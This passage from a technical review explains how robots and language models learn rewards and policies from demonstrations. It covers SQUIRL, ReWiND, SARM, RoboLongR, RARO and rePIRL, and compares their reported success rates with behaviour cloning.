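*SQUIRL* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) trained a robot to attempt a new task after a single recording of it, with no practice on that task. The robot has to pick up a bottle, pour an iron pebble from it into the right container and put the bottle back on the table, all within 100 steps. It succeeded 90% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen before, compared with 68% for a cloned policy trained on the same range of tasks and 56% for a policy cloned from the single recording alone.

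Before that, the robot had learned from 117 recordings of similar tasks and practised 90 times. A person took one to two minutes to make each recording, or two to four hours for the whole set. The tasks differed only in the positions and colours of the containers and in which one was the target. The robot could therefore learn to grasp, carry and pour from the earlier recordings, and it needed the new one only to learn where to do these things.

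Wu and colleagues also tested a longer task in simulation, in which a robot had up to 1,024 steps to pick up a box, carry it and drop it in the right place. The robot succeeded in 95% of attempts on new versions of the task using camera images, compared with 76.5% for cloning. But the versions differed only in the drop location, so the new recording had to supply just one number. An additional input indicated which stage the robot had reached, which removed much of the difficulty of a task with stages. These results therefore don't show that one recording is enough for a long task of an unfamiliar kind.

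SQUIRL needs less practice partly because it learns the value of each action directly, without first learning a reward. The engineer therefore has no separate reward to inspect.

### Rewards for progress

A more recent approach trains a network to estimate how much of a task is done, on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses that estimate as the reward. In Zhang, Luo and colleagues' *ReWiND* (2025), the network takes the video so far and a written instruction, and learns to predict what share of the recording has passed. At step 30 of a 60-step recording, the correct output is 0.5. The training assumes only that a successful recording shows steady progress. It doesn't require the expert to be optimal under the resulting reward, so this isn't quite IRL.

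Successful recordings don't show what failure looks like, so Zhang and colleagues create failures by playing part of a video backwards. A robot that has just grasped a cup, for example, then appears to drop it. If the reversal begins at step 30 and lasts ten steps, the target reward falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the network learns to lower the reward when the task goes wrong.

ReWiND learned from about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 runs from Open-X, a public collection of robot recordings. A new task then needed a written instruction but no demonstration. Zhang and colleagues report that ReWiND did twice as well as competing methods in simulation and improved the success of a real two-armed robot fivefold. During practice, a person still had to tell the robot when it had succeeded, though the researchers note that someone had to be there anyway to reset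 the scene.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress in tasks whose duration varies widely. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of folding a T-shirt. One person may need many movements to flatten the shirt and another only a few, so the same flat shirt can appear 20% of the way through one recording and 80% of the way through another. The paper's annotators instead marked the start and end of each stage. If flattening takes up 40% of an average recording, a flat shirt always counts as 40% done.

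Chen and colleagues used this reward to improve behaviour cloning by giving more weight to parts of the recordings that made progress and less to fumbling. The robot folded a flattened T-shirt in 83% of attempts and a crumpled one in 67%, compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary cloning. These results are for cloning, not IRL, but they show that judging existing recordings can help a great deal when the recordings vary in quality. However, people have to label the stages again for each new task. *SARM2* (2026) tries to avoid this by recognising a fixed set of basic actions that many tasks share.

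### When the picture looks right but the task isn't done

To put an object away in a drawer, a robot has to open the drawer, put the object in and close it. If it closes the drawer without putting anything in, the final picture looks the same as it would after a success. The reward therefore has to depend on a record of what has already happened, as it does when the courier has to fetch a key before reaching the door counts.

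*RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the network a memory and trains it on recordings with the stages in the wrong order. For example, opening, placing and closing becomes opening, closing and placing, and the target drops to zero from the first misplaced step. During practice, the system also receives a signal at the end of each run showing whether the task succeeded. If three runs in a row fail on the same task although the predicted progress rose above 0.65 in each, an update lowers the reward for all three.

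They trained the reward on 20 demonstrations of each of 88 simulated tasks and 4,000 runs from Open-X. They then tested it on 18 other long tasks, such as stacking chairs and emptying a dishwasher. For each of these, the learner received 20 demonstrations, cloned them and practised for 200,000 steps. The table shows average success rates. The order of the stages matters a lot in the first group of nine tasks and is more flexible in the second.

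| Method | All 18 tasks | Order matters | Flexible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 7.8% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Practice with success or failure as the only reward | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| Practice with ReWiND's reward | 22.6% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| Practice with RoboLongR's reward | 31.8% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

Practice didn't help when the learner was rewarded only for completing the task, probably because it rarely did so and all its failures scored the same. A progress reward gives higher scores to failures that came closer to success.

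Removing the wrong-order recordings lowered the success rate the most, from 31.8% to 24.3%. Removing the corrections after failures lowered it to 28.4%. On a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations for each of four tasks and the same amount of practice, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts and ReWiND in 10.

About two thirds of the attempts in simulation still failed, and the reward may be part of the reason. At every step, the robot receives a reward equal to its predicted progress, and the run ends when it succeeds. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays at 90% progress for the full 500 steps collects about 89 points, while one that finishes immediately collects about 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this incentive to delay finishing. They add that the wrong-order training can penalise orders that would have worked, and that a correction lowers the reward even for the parts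 of a failed run that went well.

### Which of these saves human effort?

Ranking by noise or by time reduces the total human work by replacing some of it with computation, provided that the first policy is good enough for its better and worse runs to differ in ways that matter. Combining demonstrations with comparisons also reduces the total, though only Ibarz and colleagues measured this here in hours of human time. Their figures are probably optimistic for real judges, who made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, enough to seriously harm results in Montezuma's Revenge.

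Learning from related tasks reduces the number of recordings needed for each new task, but requires others in advance. Suppose a robot would need ten recordings to learn each new pouring task separately. SQUIRL needs 117 in advance and then one per task, so it breaks even at the thirteenth new task. A laboratory with only one task to teach would do less work by making the ten recordings. SQUIRL's approach can save effort even on one task if somebody else has already made the advance recordings, as with Open-X.

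RoboLongR got better results than the other methods from the same 20 demonstrations of each new task, but it didn't reduce that number. It also used 1,760 simulated demonstrations of other tasks, equivalent to about 98 extra demonstrations for each of the 18 test tasks. Chen and colleagues didn't test cloning or an adversarial method with 118 demonstrations per task, so it is unclear whether training the reward model worked better than collecting more demonstrations of the test tasks would have.

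Stage labels and success signals mostly replace demonstrations with other human work. Marking the stages in a video is easier than operating a robot arm, but the number of marks grows with the number of stages, so 100 recordings of a ten-stage task contain 1,000 segments to mark. A success signal takes one judgement per run, however long the task is, and in simulation a program can make that judgement automatically. On a real robot, somebody may have to watch every practice run and put everything back afterwards, and RoboLongR's real tasks took up to 120 runs each.

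## Do the same limits apply to language models?

A robot needs someone to put everything back after each practice run, but a language model practising on text does not. Writing is still a long task in the sense used here, because the model produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a decision. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The models in that paper could write up to 3,000 tokens per answer, which makes H fifty times as large as in the courier's errand.

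The learner knows the transition rule exactly, and chance plays no part in it. If a model writes "7", the new text always ends in "7". The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes this environment as tree-shaped. Because the state contains everything written so far, two different texts never lead to the same state. Llama 3, a model from Meta, chooses from about 128,000 tokens, so two tokens can lead to about 16 billion different states.

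Bounds that depend on the number of states are therefore useless for language models. But the tree structure of text makes practice easier, because a learner can start from any point in a demonstration by copying the text before it. The backward method of Swamy and colleagues needs such restarts.

### When the model uses tools

An *agent* is a language model that acts on something outside its text, for example by typing commands into a computer's terminal. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) describes an agent's history as terminal outputs alternating with the agent's actions. The agent chooses every token of a command, but the computer produces the reply. Even if the computer's files fully determine that reply, the agent hasn't seen all of them, so it can't know whether a test will pass until it runs the test.

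This brings back some of the courier's difficulties. The learner has to practise on a working computer, and restarting halfway through a task means restoring the files as well as the text. Some mistakes also become permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, whereas a model that makes an arithmetic error can correct it in the text that follows.

### What is left for the demonstrations to settle

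Engineers usually train language models on demonstrations by *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability of each token in the expert's text. This is behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss. The model uses the same network at every step, and if only the correctness of the final answer counts, the total reward is at most 1. Foster and colleagues' bound on cloning then doesn't grow with length.

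Zeng and colleagues cite that result, but elsewhere in their survey they warn that cloning's loss can grow with the square of the horizon. This quadratic growth comes from analyses with dense reward that use either a separate rule or an error rate for each step, so it fits language models less well. But the more favourable result assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how much this matters.

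Pretraining also narrows the choice of policies. Before it sees any demonstrations, a model has learned to predict text from a huge collection, so it already gives most continuations almost no probability. IRL methods for language models often keep this knowledge by penalising the learner for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model they started with. The best policy is then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

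Here x is the prompt, y is a complete answer, π_ref is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 20% of the time. With β = 1, a reward 3 points higher for the right answer multiplies its odds by 20 and raises its probability to 83%. If the reference model never gives the right answer, no reward can make that answer possible. The demonstrations are therefore needed only to select among answers that the model might already give, though it is hard to say how many demonstrations this saves.

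The same formula shows why IRL might add nothing to cloning. For any policy π that gives only answers the reference model might give, set the reward to β log(π/π_ref). The formula then returns π, so every such policy is optimal for some reward. Zeng and colleagues write IRL as the fine-tuning objective plus a requirement that the policy be optimal for an allowed reward. If every reward is allowed, that requirement excludes none of these policies, and IRL has the same solution as cloning. This is the equivalence between IRL and maximum likelihood in deterministic environments. When the model uses tools, the equivalence holds only approximately in a finite sample.

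IRL can still help if the allowed rewards are simpler than the policies, if the demonstrations leave something out, or if training falls short of the ideal solution. Zeng and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter language model already trained to imitate UltraChat, a collection of conversations written by another model. In each round, the language model wrote replies to the prompts, and a reward model learned to score the recorded replies above them, using the formula for preference comparisons. The language model was then trained to earn higher scores from the reward model. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of 80 conversation questions, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two.

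The learner therefore improved further by using conversations it had already cloned, although some of the gain may come from the extra computation. A related method, SPIN, compares the policy's own probabilities instead of using a separate reward model. It reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two.

### Demonstrations that leave out the reasoning

An expert's answer to a maths problem may show the result but not the working. A model that clones such answers learns to state results without working them out. Maximum likelihood would have to add up the probability of the expert's answer over every possible chain of reasoning, which is far too many to list. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid this by learning a reward that depends only on the question and the answer. Their method, RARO, works like this:

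1. The model reads a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer.
2. The same network then acts as a critic. It compares the expert's answer with the model's and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns a point for picking the expert's answer, and the model earns a point if the critic picks the model's answer instead. A tie earns each of them part of a point.
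4. Reinforcement learning updates the network in both roles.

The table compares RARO with other ways of training the same models. In Countdown problems, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The poetry score is the share of the model's poems that GPT-5, another language model, chose over the expert's poem.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | General maths, 7 billion | Poems, 7 billion |
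|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Cloning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Practice, rewarded for making the expert's answer probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Practice with an automatic answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | none available |

As the theory of simple rewards would predict, RARO came closest to matching training with an answer checker on Countdown, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The gap was larger in general maths, where checking an answer can mean solving the whole problem. However, the critic always receives the expert's answer alongside the model's, so if a problem has only one right result, it can just compare the two.

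On Countdown, RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while cloning stayed at 40.7%. The model had learned to try a combination, reject it if the result was too high, and try another, so longer reasoning gave it more chances to correct a mistake. The expert's answers don't include these steps, so longer reasoning didn't require longer demonstrations.

RARO is sensitive to how it is trained, though. On general maths with the smallest model, it scored 41.3% and cloning scored 35.7%, but RARO's score fell to 35.4% when Cai and colleagues stopped training the critic on a store of past answers. Its scores on the poems swung during training. RARO also needed more training rounds on Countdown than the method that used a checker.

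### Rewards for single steps

If the demonstrations include the reasoning, a learner can try to score each step. But as with the courier in the corridor, demonstrations alone can't show whether the reward for a correct solution comes all at the end or is spread across the steps. In a tree without discounting, each state records how it was reached, so any two rewards that give every complete text the same total differ only by shaping.

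*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) supplies the missing information by adding deliberate mistakes to copies of the expert's solutions, such as changing a number or turning a plus sign into a minus. A critic then learns to tell good solutions from bad ones. The good ones are the expert's originals and any of the learner's solutions that reach the same final answer. The bad ones are the altered copies and the learner's other solutions. The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one.

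The experiments covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. When only the last token was scored, IRL beat cloning in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, but only three of these gains were clearly larger than the margin of error. All three were on GSM8K, school maths problems with solutions written by people, where IRL gained about 14 to 16 points. Scoring every token was much less stable. On GSM8K, one model reached 85.8% when only the last token was scored, 38.4% when every token was scored, and 70.1% with cloning.

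Fanconi and colleagues say their method needs no external checker, but comparing final answers with the expert's serves nearly the same purpose on problems with a single numerical answer. In a test on GSM8K with a smaller model, accuracy was 56% with this comparison and 31% without it.

Using the learned reward to choose among 16 solutions from a model gave higher accuracy than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The rewards could also help locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues planted one error in each of several correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the score. With a score for every token, the drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. This was a fairly easy test, because the critic had trained on the same kinds of planted errors.

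Wu and colleagues' method, rePIRL, also learns a reward for each token. The expert was another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 maths problems and 7,000 coding problems. That makes 28,000 demonstrations for each subject. In each round:

1. The learner writes four solutions to each problem, and a checker marks them right or wrong.
2. The right ones join the expert's solutions.
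3. An update raises the average token reward on this combined set and lowers it on the wrong solutions. Wrong solutions count for more if the current reward rates them highly but the learner seldom writes them.
4. The learner practises with a reward that combines the checker's verdict with a small contribution from the token rewards.

Step 3 uses weighting because maximum entropy IRL compares the expert with the best policy for the current reward, which the learner hasn't reached yet. The table shows the average share of problems solved on five maths tests and two coding tests.

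| Method | Maths, 3 billion parameters | Coding, 3 billion | Maths, 4 billion | Coding, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Cloning | 20.6% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Practice with the checker only | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| Cloning, then practice with the checker | 25.7% | 21.6% | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

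Cloning 28,000 solutions made both models worse, so a shortage of demonstrations is unlikely to be the main problem. The small models may be unable to reproduce the reasoning of a much more capable model, which would be a case of misspecification.

In maths, IRL improves only slightly on the checker alone. For the smaller model, about three quarters of the gain comes from one competition with 30 problems, of which rePIRL solved three and the checker-only model solved one. When Wu and colleagues had the models answer each maths problem 16 times instead of once, the gains shrank from 1.8 and 3.2 points to 0.7 and 1.2. The checker also matters to the learned reward. Without the learner's own correct solutions among the good examples, the smaller model's maths average fell to 31.7%, the same as with the checker alone.

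Token rewards may be most useful on problems the model can't yet solve. Wu and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed. With the checker's verdict as the reward, the model made almost no progress for a long time, because nearly every attempt scored zero. With the learned token reward, it improved early and reached a higher accuracy.

The main experiments with these methods keep the set of demonstrations fixed, so they can't show how few are enough or how that number grows with the length of the text. Cai and colleagues leave the sample complexity of RARO open.

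### Long tasks in a terminal

Dang, Just and Jia did vary length, but they used supervised fine-tuning, so their results are about behaviour cloning, not IRL. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate recordings of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completing tasks in a terminal. They used the same recordings in every experiment but cut each one to roughly its first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The trained model then attempted each task in the Terminal-Bench test set eight times.

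| Tokens used from each recording | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Training time in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

When trained on short recordings, the agent tended to stop too early. With longer ones, it learned to recover from errors, and the number of successes that involved a recovery rose from 61 at 4,000 tokens to 82 at 12,000. At 16,000 tokens the number was 83, but the agent often continued longer than it needed to, and its successful runs took 12.7 rounds on average, up from 10.8 at 12,000.

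Dang and colleagues explain the levelling off as a trade-off. The later parts of a recording show behaviour that the earlier parts don't, but they also vary more between recordings, because each run has by then encountered different errors and outputs. The same number of recordings is therefore a less reliable guide to what to do late in a task. The experiment doesn't show how many recordings a longer task needs, because the tasks and the number of recordings stayed the same.

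Training on selected long recordings worked better than training on all of them. Dang and colleagues first trained the model on the opening parts, then continued with the later parts to which this model assigned the highest probability. Successful attempts at 16,000 tokens rose from 110 to 126. With only half of the later parts, the model still succeeded 122 times, and training took 23% less time.
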